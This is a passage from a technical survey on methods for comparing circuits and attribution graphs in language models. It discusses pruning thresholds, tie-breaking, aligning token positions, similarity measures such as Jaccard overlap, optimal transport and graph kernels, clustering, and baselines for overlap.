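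A fixed count can also force an arbitrary choice. In prompt A, e5 and e6 have the same influence, so either could take fifth place. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers scored the features of a cross-layer transcoder by ablating them one at a time. Most ablations had no effect. In Gemma-2 2B, only about 185 features on average had any effect, so a larger budget left places to be filled at random.

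Larger budgets tend to raise overlap as well. Li and Subramani kept the top K% of heads and MLP blocks for each prompt, then measured the share of components in each prompt's circuit that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. With EAP-IG, one of their two scoring methods, the median share was 88.6% at K = 10% and 98.0% at K = 30%. Part of this increase is simple arithmetic, since larger selections from the same pool can differ less, and at K = 100% every circuit would be identical.

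An absolute threshold keeps every edge whose effect exceeds a fixed value, so the graph's size depends on the overall strength of the effects. Suppose prompt A's edges have effects of 5.0, 2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 in logits, and the same edges have half the effect on prompt B. A threshold of 0.8 keeps four edges for prompt A and two for prompt B, giving an overlap of 0.5. Keeping a fixed share or a fixed count of three edges would have given identical graphs.

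Researchers can also look for the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness target. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues made the circuits for different tasks 85% faithful before comparing them, so the circuits reproduce the model's behavior about equally well even if they differ in size. But on single prompts, adding edges can make faithfulness much worse, as with the 31-edge circuit for verb agreement, so a circuit that reaches the target may miss it again if a few more edges are added.

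In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied transformers trained to predict the next step of a proof. They ranked the nodes of each model and looked for the smallest tested circuit whose loss, with everything else ablated, stayed within a budget. If no tested circuit met the budget, they used the one with the lowest loss. Raising the budget from 0.04 to 0.20 increased the share of successful searches from 30% to 76% and shrank the average circuit from about 62,000 nodes to 41,000.

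The budget changed which models appeared to have the larger circuits. Sheng and Fu gave all the models the same reinforcement learning but varied the training before it. At a budget of 0.04, models that had first learned both single-rule and multi-rule proofs had larger circuits than models that had learned only single-rule proofs. At 0.08 and above, the order reversed.

### One graph pruned several ways

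Since any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, a researcher can try several and see which edges survive. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, traced one attribution graph per prompt and pruned it under B configurations, each with its own node and edge thresholds. Every edge e gets a stability score:

s(e) = (number of configurations that keep e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the strict consensus, or core. Parekh calls edges with scores of at least 0.5 but below 1 contingent and treats them as possible alternative pathways. Edges below 0.5 count as noise. Because the tracing happens only once, the extra pruning and scoring added 5.5% to the running time.

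The consensus is informative only if the configurations are not nested, meaning that no pruned graph contains the next. The three thresholds above are nested. On prompt A, 0.65 keeps e1 and e2, 0.80 adds e3, and 0.85 adds e4. The stability scores are 1 for e1 and e2, 2/3 for e3, and 1/3 for e4. The consensus is e1 and e2, the same edges that the tightest threshold keeps. This always happens with nested configurations, because an edge that survives the tightest pruning survives all the others.

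Parekh found that the consensus across node and edge thresholds of (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99) matched a single configuration on all 50 prompts tested in Gemma-2 2B. Parekh therefore varied the two thresholds in opposite directions. A setting of (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes but many of the edges between them, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps many nodes but fewer of their edges. With nine configurations of this kind, the consensus matched a single configuration on only 8 of the 50 prompts, and on none of 20 prompts in Llama-3.2 1B.

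The nine prunings of the same graph, which differed only in their thresholds, had a mean pairwise Jaccard overlap of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. So if a researcher prunes the graphs for two prompts at different thresholds and gets an overlap of 0.35, the thresholds alone could explain the low overlap. These numbers are not a baseline for graphs pruned at the same thresholds, because Parekh deliberately chose different ones.

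The consensus from the nine configurations retained 81% of the total absolute edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Parekh describes consensus circuits as about 40 times smaller than the union, which contains every edge that at least one configuration keeps. This ratio matches a run with three nested configurations, where the consensus had 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union. In that run the consensus was just the tightest pruning, so the ratio is not evidence that combining configurations helps.

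To test whether the core affects the answer, Parekh patched its nodes on 20 prompts with activations from a prompt that had a different answer, then measured how far the logits moved toward that answer. The mean shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for an equal number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence. Patching every node in the union produced a shift of 34.2, so the core's shift was 57% as large.

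This is good evidence that the core matters, but weaker evidence that agreement between thresholds identifies which parts of the graph matter. The appendix lists the same difference between core and matched nodes (17.8) among its results for three configurations, so the patching test may also have used the tightest pruning. An edge's stability score predicted its estimated ablation effect only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

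The experiments covered short factual prompts, such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia, in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Parekh leaves open whether the results extend to larger models or more complex behavior. The scores also depend on which configurations the researcher includes.

Most importantly for comparing prompts, edges that survive every threshold on one prompt may be absent on another. Suppose that on prompt D, the influences of 0.50 and 0.20 belong to two edges that prompt A doesn't use. Those edges would survive all three thresholds, as e1 and e2 do on prompt A. Each prompt would then have a stable core, but the two cores would have no edges in common.

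Comparing cores can still remove some differences that come only from the cut-off. The core for prompt B is also e1 and e2, so its overlap with the core for prompt A is 1, compared with 0.5 at the single threshold of 0.80. However, this comparison leaves out any real differences among weaker edges.

### Ties and the choice of circuit

Sheng and Fu also tested how much the choice of circuit and ranking affects a claim that two circuits match. Instead of comparing prompts, they compared two trained models, an ordinary (dense) transformer and a sparse version in which training kept 75% of the weights at zero. The proofs were in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Names and irrelevant premises varied at random, but the proof rules stayed the same, so the task should not explain differences between circuits.

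They extracted three kinds of circuit from each model:

- The core circuit is a compact set of MLP neurons and attention outputs that preserves the model's prediction.
- The extended support graph also includes components that read, write and route information.
- The fixed-loss graph is the smallest tested circuit within the loss budget.

These circuits contain different kinds of nodes, so Sheng and Fu compared each circuit only with its counterpart in the other model. They grouped the connections by layer, component type and role in the proof tasks, then compared the ten highest-scoring groups. On proofs both models solved, the mean Jaccard overlap was 0.163. Random selections weighted by the groups' scores gave 0.155, so the observed overlap was close to chance. The overlap between the dense model and one that was 50% sparse was further above chance, at 0.326 against a random baseline of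 0.186.

The overlap between the ten highest-ranked attention heads was much higher, at 0.666. The July 2026 abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* described the selected heads as stable, while the overlap between connections was low and depended on which circuit the researchers reported. The current version no longer supports the claim that the heads are stable.

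The high overlap depended on how Sheng and Fu broke ties between heads. They had ranked heads by how many selected connections passed through them, and many heads had the same count. Their program broke ties by the order in which it listed them, which favored the same heads in both models. When they broke ties at random, leaving the graphs and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028. Ranking heads by the measured effect of ablating them gave an overlap of 0.006, about what two random selections of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would give.

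Two prompts in one model would not necessarily have equally low overlap. The dense and sparse models came from separate training runs, so heads with the same number need not have the same function. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports about 40–50% overlap between the top heads of GPT-2 and those of a sparse model made by training GPT-2 further. But ties can distort a comparison of prompts in the same way. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule along with the type of circuit, the pruning threshold and the random baseline.

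The measured overlap between circuits also depends on whether the search removes mainly nodes or edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* used a search that favored circuits with few edges but did not penalize nodes. Two circuits for the name-completion task had a Jaccard overlap of 64.2% for nodes but only 4.1% for edges. One circuit contained 68% of all the nodes and the other 73%, and two random sets of those sizes would have an overlap of about 54%. Most of the node overlap could therefore be due to the search removing so few nodes.

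## Matching two graphs and measuring their similarity

Researchers have to decide which nodes correspond before they can count the edges that two graphs share. Heads, MLP blocks and features are easy to match, but token positions are harder because prompts differ in length and word order. The eighth word is "Dallas" in "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the final "is" in "Dallas is in a state whose capital is", so a head that reads from the eighth position on both prompts is doing different things.

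The two graphs also need to divide the model into the same nodes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) splits each attention head into query, key, value and output nodes, while other researchers use one node per head. A head's query specifies what to attend to, and its keys determine which positions match. With one node per head, a component that feeds the query on one prompt and the keys on another has the same edge to that head in both graphs.

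### Ignoring token positions

The simplest solution is to ignore token positions and give each component a single node. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, drops positions before counting the edges and components that two circuits share.

Combining an edge's scores across positions can hide differences between prompts. If a head reads from "Dallas" on one prompt and from "capital" on another, the graphs may still show the same edge. Combining scores can also make a shared edge seem to be missing. If an edge's scores at different positions cancel out on one prompt but not on the other, only one graph will include it.

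*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured how much cancellation changes edge rankings in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The researchers ranked edges by the sum of their absolute scores, then again after letting positive and negative scores cancel across the positions of each prompt. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, whereas applying one rule to different subsets of prompts produced a difference of 3.9%. Summing across positions can also rank an edge with small effects at many positions above an edge with one large effect. Ranking edges by their largest effect at any position, instead of their total, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

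Ignoring position matters less when all the prompts have the same layout. In their study of copying, Makou and colleagues compared how attribution was spread over five token positions for edges shared by two circuits. The spreads had an average cosine similarity of 0.978 to 0.990, depending on the model, when the copied words came from different frequency ranges. When the words came from the same range, the similarity was 0.981 to 0.995, a statistically reliable but tiny difference.

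### Aligning positions by role

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* gives each component a separate node at every token position, so it needs edges between positions, which ordinary edge attribution patching does not score. For example, an attention head at the last word might read from "Dallas". The head's output depends on its query at the last word and on the keys and values at all the positions it can read from. Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) replaces one of these vectors, such as the value at "Dallas", with its counterpart from a corrupted prompt. It then recomputes the head's output and, as in ordinary edge attribution patching, multiplies the change by a gradient to estimate the replacement's effect.

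To align prompts of different lengths, the researchers use a schema, which divides every prompt into labeled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could form a span called "subject". In another prompt, the two words "Black Plague" could fill the same span. Each span then acts as one position in a simplified graph. An edge e between two spans gets the score

g_S(e) = (1/|D|) Σ_x Σ_e′ g_x(e′)

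The inner sum covers every token-level edge e′ that connects those two spans in prompt x, and the outer sum averages over the |D| prompts in the dataset. To compare two prompts, a researcher could skip the averaging and build a simplified graph for each.

A language model can write the schema. In the paper's procedure, it drafts three versions from different samples of prompts, merges them into one, and assigns the tokens of every prompt to spans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well, but Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o produced too many invalid assignments. The schemas improved when the researchers also marked the tokens that most affected the model they were studying. On the task with years, the schema written with these marks separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human-designed schema did, while the schema written without them put all four digits into one span.

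Tests of the method covered the year task, the name-completion task and a test of gender bias, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Circuits that took position into account reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored it. Some of this difference comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every position. Schemas made with marked tokens gave circuits about as faithful as those from human-designed schemas, and sometimes more faithful.

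Alignment by role still merges everything within a span, so positive and negative scores can cancel there too. It can also split a shared mechanism if the schema gives different labels to words that the model processes the same way. The main limitation is that the spans have to come in the same order in every prompt. For example, one prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and another the same sentence with "John and Mary" at the start. If the labels are "recipient" and "giver", their order differs between the two prompts. Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so an edge from the recipient's name to the giver's first mention is possible in the first prompt but not in the second. The labels "first name" and "second name" keep the order the same, but then the right answer in one prompt is matched with the wrong answer in the other.

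### Grouping features into supernodes

A strict feature-by-feature comparison treats the Texas and California features as a mismatch, so researchers group features with similar functions into supernodes and can then compare the groups.

Grouping the features of one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini do it instead. The model first describes each feature, using five texts that activate it and the tokens that it most promotes or suppresses. It then works in three phases:

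1. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out irrelevant ones.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds them to the groups, creating new groups only rarely.
3. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves features that are in the wrong place.

This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 features. To test whether the groups made sense, Patel and colleagues gave a language model the description of a group and asked it to pick the group's feature out of ten. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for the pipeline's groupings of the top 50 features, compared with 66.6% for groups made by people and 22.1% for random groups.

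They also traced 100 questions like the Dallas one in Gemma-2-2B, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

These results show that the pipeline can annotate a single graph. To match two graphs, someone still has to decide that a "Texas" group in one corresponds to a "California" group in the other. The grouping also depends on the prompt, so the same feature can end up in different groups in two graphs. For the Dallas prompt, the instructions suggest that nearby Southern states might form one group while Texas stays separate. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also examines this dependence of grouping on the prompt.

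Features with similar descriptions can have different functions. The pipeline ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features, so it could group two Texas features together even if one helps produce the answer and the other belongs to a separate pathway. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture already known structure.

*ADAG* (2026) groups nodes by attribution profiles, which are based on what activates each node and what it contributes to the output. One of its quality checks measures how often nodes with opposite effects are put in the same group. Mixing them is a problem when researchers add up the edges between groups, because an edge that promotes the answer could cancel one that suppresses it.

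### Counting what two graphs share

Once the nodes correspond, the simplest scores compare sets of edges. As a formula, the Jaccard overlap of two edge sets A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, graph A has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on edges 1, 2 and 3, and graph B has the same weights on edges 1, 2 and 4. The graphs share two of their four distinct edges, so their Jaccard index J is 0.5.

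Computing the overlap takes one pass through the edges, but it ignores their weights. Suppose two graphs both contain edges 1, 2 and 3, with weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 in one and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 in the other. Their overlap is 1, the maximum, although each relies mainly on an edge that hardly matters in the other. An edge also counts as shared even if it promotes the answer on one prompt and suppresses it on the other.

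The score also depends on the type of node. Li and Subramani compared circuits for two closely related sets of science questions. The overlap ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across models when the nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks, but from 0.35 to 0.56 when they were neurons. A fixed threshold for calling two prompts similar, such as an overlap of 0.5, therefore makes sense only for a specified type of node.

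When one graph is much larger than the other, Jaccard overlap is low even if the larger graph contains the whole smaller one. Directed containment detects this:

C(A in B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Suppose a model uses a shortcut on one prompt and the same shortcut plus a two-step route on another. The first graph might have 10 edges, all of which are among the second graph's 40. The Jaccard overlap is then 10/40, or 0.25. Containment, the fraction of one graph's edges that appear in the other, is 1 for the first graph in the second and 0.25 for the second in the first. Together, these containment scores show that the second graph extends the first. But a high containment score may only reflect the size of the larger graph, since a graph with every edge in the model contains every circuit.

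*Circuit Compositions* (2024) divides the number of shared nodes by the size of the smaller circuit, which always gives the higher of the two containment values. For circuits that reverse, swap or shift the items in a sequence, this score was around 0.60, while the Jaccard overlap was 0.36 to 0.42. The higher score doesn't mean that the circuits are more similar, because two circuits of equal size that share 60% of their nodes have a Jaccard overlap of 0.6 / (2 − 0.6), or 0.43.

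### Comparing edge scores

Researchers can avoid pruning altogether by comparing the scores of all the edges. Sun gives every edge a score equal to the average change in the model's loss or other performance measure when that edge is ablated, then compares the rankings of the edges using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_e² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of edges and d_e is the difference between edge e's ranks in the two graphs. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the small example, edges 1 and 2 keep their ranks while edges 3 and 4 swap third and fourth place. The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

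Sorting the edges is fast, but scoring them all can be slow. The bigger problem is that unimportant edges can dominate the result. Suppose the model has 96 more edges, all with a weight of zero on both prompts. Allowing for ties, the correlation falls to 0.67. If those edges instead have tiny, random weights, the expected correlation is only about 0.06, even though edges 1 to 4 still carry nearly all the weight. Gemma-2-2B has over 79,000 edges in Sun's version of the graph, so a low correlation could come mostly from noise among edges that barely affect the answer. Ranks also discard magnitudes, so an edge that ranks first on both prompts contributes the same amount whether it has half of the total effect or nearly all of it.

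Another approach compares the weights themselves. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, compare circuits for different patterns of logical reasoning, each averaged over several prompts. One of their measures is a weighted Jaccard distance:

d_Jac = 1 − Σ min(a_e, b_e) / Σ max(a_e, b_e)

The weights of edge e in the two graphs are a_e and b_e, and the sums cover every edge that occurs in either graph. Another measure is a weighted edit distance, which adds up the changes that would make the weights equal:

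d_Edit = Σ |a_e − b_e| / Σ max(a_e, b_e)

(Both original formulas also include a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.)

In the small example, edges 3 and 4 each differ by 0.2, so the total difference is 0.4. Dividing this by the sum of the larger weights, 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, gives an edit distance of 0.33. The weighted Jaccard distance is 1 − 0.8/1.2, also 0.33.

The two distances always agree, apart from the effect of the tiny constant, because the difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. Similar results from these two measures are therefore not independent support. Lei and colleagues describe their three measures as complementary and use them to study how much training a model on one reasoning pattern affects its performance on another.

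This distance takes as little computation as ordinary Jaccard overlap, and it correctly separates the weights of 0.90 and 0.05 in the earlier example, giving a distance of 0.92. But it is sensitive to overall strength. If every weight is twice as large on one prompt as on the other, the distance is 0.5, even though the relative weights are identical. Dividing each graph's weights by their total removes this effect but also hides any real difference in strength.

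### Allowing near matches

The weighted edit distance requires researchers to know already which edges correspond. Graph edit distance is more general. It is the lowest total cost of turning one graph into another by adding, removing or changing nodes and edges. If the nodes have no known identities, the search has to consider different ways of pairing them, and two 20-node graphs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Borgwardt, Ghisu and colleagues (2020) note in *Graph Kernels* that even the simpler problem of checking whether one graph contains another is NP-complete. Comparing circuits avoids this search because head 9 in layer 9 is the same head on every prompt.

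Fixed identities can be too strict, though. If two heads do the same job and the model uses a different one on each prompt, all the measures so far treat them as unrelated. Optimal transport allows partial matches. It treats the edge weights of one graph as piles of sand and finds the cheapest way to rearrange them into the piles of the other. Lei and colleagues first divide each graph's weights by their total, then calculate

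d_OT = min Σ T(e, e′) · c(e, e′)

T(e, e′) is the amount of weight moved from edge e in one graph to edge e′ in the other. The total moved out of each edge in the first graph, and into each edge in the second, must equal that edge's own weight. The cost c(e, e′) reflects how different the two edges are. Lei and colleagues suggest basing it on layer, head, component type and distance between token positions.

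In the small example, edges 1 and 2 already match, so their weight stays in place and adds nothing to the distance between the graphs. The remaining 0.2 moves from edge 3 to edge 4. If these two edges are close together, with a distance of 0.1 between them, the distance between the graphs is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the edges are far apart, with a distance of 1, it is 0.2.

The calculation takes more compute than the others because it compares every edge in one circuit with every edge in the other. For two circuits with 1,000 edges each, T has a million entries, although fast approximations exist. The result also depends on the researcher's choice of costs. A cost based on layers would treat edges from heads in neighboring layers as close substitutes, even if the heads do very different things. For example, on some name-completion prompts, Franco and colleagues found that head 6 in layer 8 of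 GPT-2 small suppresses the wrong name, while head 9 in layer 9 copies the right one to the output. Such a cost would also exaggerate the difference between heads that do the same job in distant layers.

### Comparing the shape of the graphs

The measures so far compare edges but not how those edges connect. Graph kernels are similarity functions that can account for larger structures. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use kernels based on random walks, treelets and optimal transport to compare circuits in image classifiers.

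A walk is a sequence of nodes that follows edges through the graph. A standard random-walk kernel counts the walks that two graphs have in common:

k(G, H) = Σ λⁿ W_n(G, H), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on

W_n(G, H) is the number of ways to pair a walk of n edges in G with a walk in H that visits the same nodes in the same order. The factor λ determines how much long walks count. Dividing by the geometric mean of the graphs' similarities to themselves gives a score of 1 for identical graphs:

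κ(G, H) = k(G, H) / √(k(G, G) · k(H, H))

The toy graphs from the first section show how the kernel differs from counting shared edges. The Dallas graph is a chain, A→B→C→output. The Oakland graph has the edges A→B, B→output and C→output. The Dallas graph has three walks of one edge, two of two edges and one of three edges, for a total of six. The Oakland graph has four walks, which are its three edges and A→B→output. The graphs share only two walks, A→B and C→output. With λ = 1, the similarity is 2/√(6 × 4), or 0.41. This is lower than the Jaccard overlap of 0.5 because the graphs share no walk of more than one edge.

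If the kernel ignores which node is which, any two walks of equal length match. The same calculation then gives 11/√(14 × 10), or 0.93, so almost all the difference between the graphs disappears. Ignoring identities also takes more computation, because the kernel must pair every node in one graph with every node in the other. Two graphs with 500 nodes each have 250,000 such pairs, but at most 500 match if every node in a graph has its own label.

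A treelet is a small pattern of connected nodes that contains no loops, even when the direction of the edges is ignored. In its simplest form, a treelet kernel is

k(G, H) = Σ_t f_t(G) · f_t(H)

where f_t(G) is the number of times treelet t occurs in G. The number of possible treelets grows quickly with their size, so the kernel has to stop at small ones. Two graphs can therefore have the same small pieces but connect them differently over longer distances. A treelet also can't directly represent a two-step route with a shortcut, such as A→B→C together with A→C, because those three edges form a closed triangle.

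Banerjee and colleagues don't rely on a single similarity score. They compare a classifier's circuits for c classes of object across two kinds of image, and put the results in a table S. The entry S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i on one kind of image and the circuit for class j on the other. Their final score is

CAS = (1/c) Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij

One measure is the average similarity within a class minus the average similarity between classes. The same idea would work for prompts. A similarity of 0.8 between two prompts about capitals means much less if a prompt about capitals and a prompt about verbs score 0.7.

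Motif profiles go further and drop the identity of the nodes completely. The method comes from systems biology, where researchers use it to compare networks of genes. It counts how often each small pattern of connections occurs, then compares the count with that in randomly rewired graphs. For pattern t, the standardized count is

Z_t = (N_t − μ_t) / σ_t

where N_t is the count in the real graph, and μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation over the random graphs. Dividing every Z_t by √(Σ Z_t²) gives a profile that depends less on the size of the graph. Researchers can then compare two profiles by their cosine similarity.

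There are 16 possible patterns for three nodes with directed edges. Attribution graphs contain no cycles, which leaves only four patterns that connect all three nodes:

- a chain, A→B→C
- a fan-out, where A feeds both B and C
- a fan-in, where A and B both feed C
- a feedforward loop, where A feeds C both directly and through B

The toy Dallas graph contains two chains, while the Oakland graph contains one chain and one fan-in. We can tell from these counts alone that the Dallas computation is more sequential, without knowing what any node does. Counting such patterns could help compare graphs whose features don't match, such as those from two different models.

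Similar motif profiles are weak evidence that two prompts use the same mechanism. A graph for naming a capital and a graph for refusing a dangerous request could have identical profiles without sharing a single feature. Profiles can also look alike for a trivial reason: if the random graphs used for comparison can contain cycles, every attribution graph will seem to have unusually few. Counting motifs is manageable for pruned graphs. A graph with 100 nodes has 161,700 groups of three, though the count has to be repeated for each random graph.

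### Which number bears on sameness of mechanism

The small example with edges 1 to 4 gave an overlap of 0.5, an edit distance of 0.33 and a transport distance of either 0.02 or 0.2. The edit distance of 0.33 and the transport distance of 0.2 both reflect that 20% of each graph's weight is on an edge the other graph lacks. They differ because the edit distance adds the mismatches from both graphs and divides by 1.2. The transport distance adds information only when it uses a lower cost for moving weight between edges 3 and 4, which reduces it to 0.02. That lower cost assumes the two edges are nearly interchangeable.

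Suppose the two edges come from neighboring heads and lead to the same later head. If both edges carry the information that the state is Texas, the low cost is reasonable and 0.02 is a good summary. If edge 3 carries "Texas" but edge 4 carries a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, the mechanisms differ and 0.02 is misleading. The weights can't distinguish these cases, so an intervention is needed, such as replacing "Texas" with "California" on each edge.

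A small distance also doesn't mean the difference is unimportant. Edge 3 has only 20% of the weight, but it might be the only edge that carries the instruction to name a capital instead of a state.

Every measure here also assumes that edges 1 and 2 do the same thing in both graphs. Franco and colleagues make this assumption less risky by defining a circuit as a set of pairs, each made up of an edge and the direction of the signal it carries. If edge 1 carries a signal in different directions on the two prompts, it counts as two items. The graphs then share only edge 2 out of five distinct items, and their Jaccard overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This change of unit matters more for judging whether the mechanism is the same than the choice between Jaccard overlap and edit distance.

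### Clustering graphs and choosing a representative

With many prompts, researchers can calculate the distance between every pair of graphs and look for groups. A hundred prompts give 4,950 pairs, so a cheap measure is useful. Franco and colleagues use the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, with average-linkage clustering. Each graph starts in its own cluster, and the method repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance:

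D(K, L) = (1 / (|K| · |L|)) Σ d(i, j), for every i in K and j in L

Take four graphs, P, Q, R and S, with these invented distances:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.85 |
| S | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |

P and Q merge first, at 0.20. R joins them at 0.35, the average of 0.30 and 0.40. S joins only at 0.85. A researcher who stops merging at 0.60 gets one cluster with P, Q and R and another with only S. Franco and colleagues applied this method to name-completion prompts and found clear clusters.

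They then represent each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. In the example, P is the representative because its average distance to the other two is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for Q and 0.35 for R. P is a graph that the researchers traced, unlike an average over prompts, but it may include quirks of its own prompt. Keeping only the edges that occur in most of the cluster's graphs would leave out those quirks, but the resulting shared core might not be a working circuit for any prompt.

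Sun forms groups by linking every pair of circuits whose rank correlation reaches a cut-off. The 64 circuits came from Gemma-2-2B as it processed addition problems, with one circuit for each combination of number lengths from one to eight digits. At a cut-off of 0.4, all the circuits belonged to one group. At 0.6, there were about five groups, including separate ones for problems where the first number was longer and where the second was longer. Near 1, every circuit was on its own. Most of the groups appeared between 0.58 and 0.79, so the number of mechanisms a researcher reports depends heavily on the cut-off within this range. Linking pairs can also put two quite different circuits in the same group because both resemble a third. Average linkage reduces this risk because it considers all the distances between the circuits in two clusters.

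*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* groups prompts before building their circuits. For each prompt, the researchers find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution, then list whether each edge is in that set. Each list has roughly ten thousand to a million yes-or-no entries, depending on the model. They compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts vary most, then use k-means to divide the prompts into k clusters around k central points.

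K-means returns k clusters whether or not the prompts use k mechanisms. The researchers chose k with the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in unstructured data. This gave seven clusters for a mixture of name-completion and sequence-copying prompts in GPT-2 small. Each cluster contained prompts from only one of the two tasks, but the three clusters of copying prompts didn't correspond to the known variants of that task. For mixtures of variants within a single task, the gap statistic produced too many clusters, so the researchers set k to the number of variants in the mixture.

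To check whether the clusters were meaningful, they built a circuit for each one and compared the results with circuits from random groups of prompts. They focused on the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Clustering separated the variants in all seven pairs, and in four of them different circuits clearly accounted for different variants. Random grouping separated the variants in only two of the seven. For pairs where at least one variant's circuit worked on the other, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

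## How much overlap noise and unrelated tasks produce

Interpreting an overlap score requires a floor, the overlap to expect when no mechanism is shared, and a ceiling, the overlap between two extractions of the same circuit. Suppose the circuits for two prompts have a Jaccard overlap of 0.5. If two circuits for the same task overlap at only 0.55 when only the sample of prompts changes, then 0.5 is nearly as high as the score could be. But if circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap at 0.5, the score is no evidence of a shared mechanism.

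### The floor for random circuits

Take a model with N edges and two circuits that each keep a random fraction p of them. An edge is in both circuits with probability p², so the circuits share about p²N edges. Their sizes add up to 2pN, which counts the shared edges twice, so there are about 2pN − p²N distinct edges. The overlap to expect by chance is then about

p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

The Jaccard overlap expected by chance is 0.05 for two circuits that each keep 10% of the edges and 0.18 for two that each keep 30%. If the circuits keep different fractions p and q, the expected overlap is pq / (p + q − pq).

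The formula assumes that the method is equally likely to select any edge or node, which can be badly wrong. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so a 10% circuit contains 24 of them and the formula gives a floor of about 0.05. But Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG fills this model's circuits almost entirely with MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, even if the prompts have nothing in common.

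Circuit tracing also selects repeatedly from a small set of edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) traced 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small under many settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and the most common edge, from a late MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

A realistic baseline for overlap has to be biased toward the same units as the tracing method. Li and Subramani's random controls, for example, contain the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks as the real circuit. Tracing an unrelated task with the same method, settings and circuit size gives a stricter baseline.

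### The ceiling when only the sample changes

Tracing one task on two separate samples of the same kind of prompt gives a ceiling for overlap. The model should use the same mechanisms on both samples, so the differences between the circuits are mostly noise.

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much edge effects vary between prompts. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small on the name-completion and year tasks, without gradient approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to the variation between prompts.

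This matters most for comparisons of single prompts, where no averaging reduces the noise. An edge near the cut-off can easily appear in one prompt's graph and not in the next, even when the prompts differ only in a name. Researchers can't resample a single prompt, but they could use the overlap between prompts that differ only in their names as a rough ceiling.

Méloux and colleagues then used EAP-IG to trace circuits over whole datasets, varying the data in three ways. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from one dataset with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table shows the mean overlap between circuits within each test, for the five combinations of model and task with results for all three tests.

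| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The averages for these five are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. (The paper's averages are 0.561, 0.790 and 0.799, but the first two also include verb agreement, which had no paraphrase test.) So paraphrasing changed the circuits about as much as drawing fresh data did, or less, except on the year task in the base Llama model.

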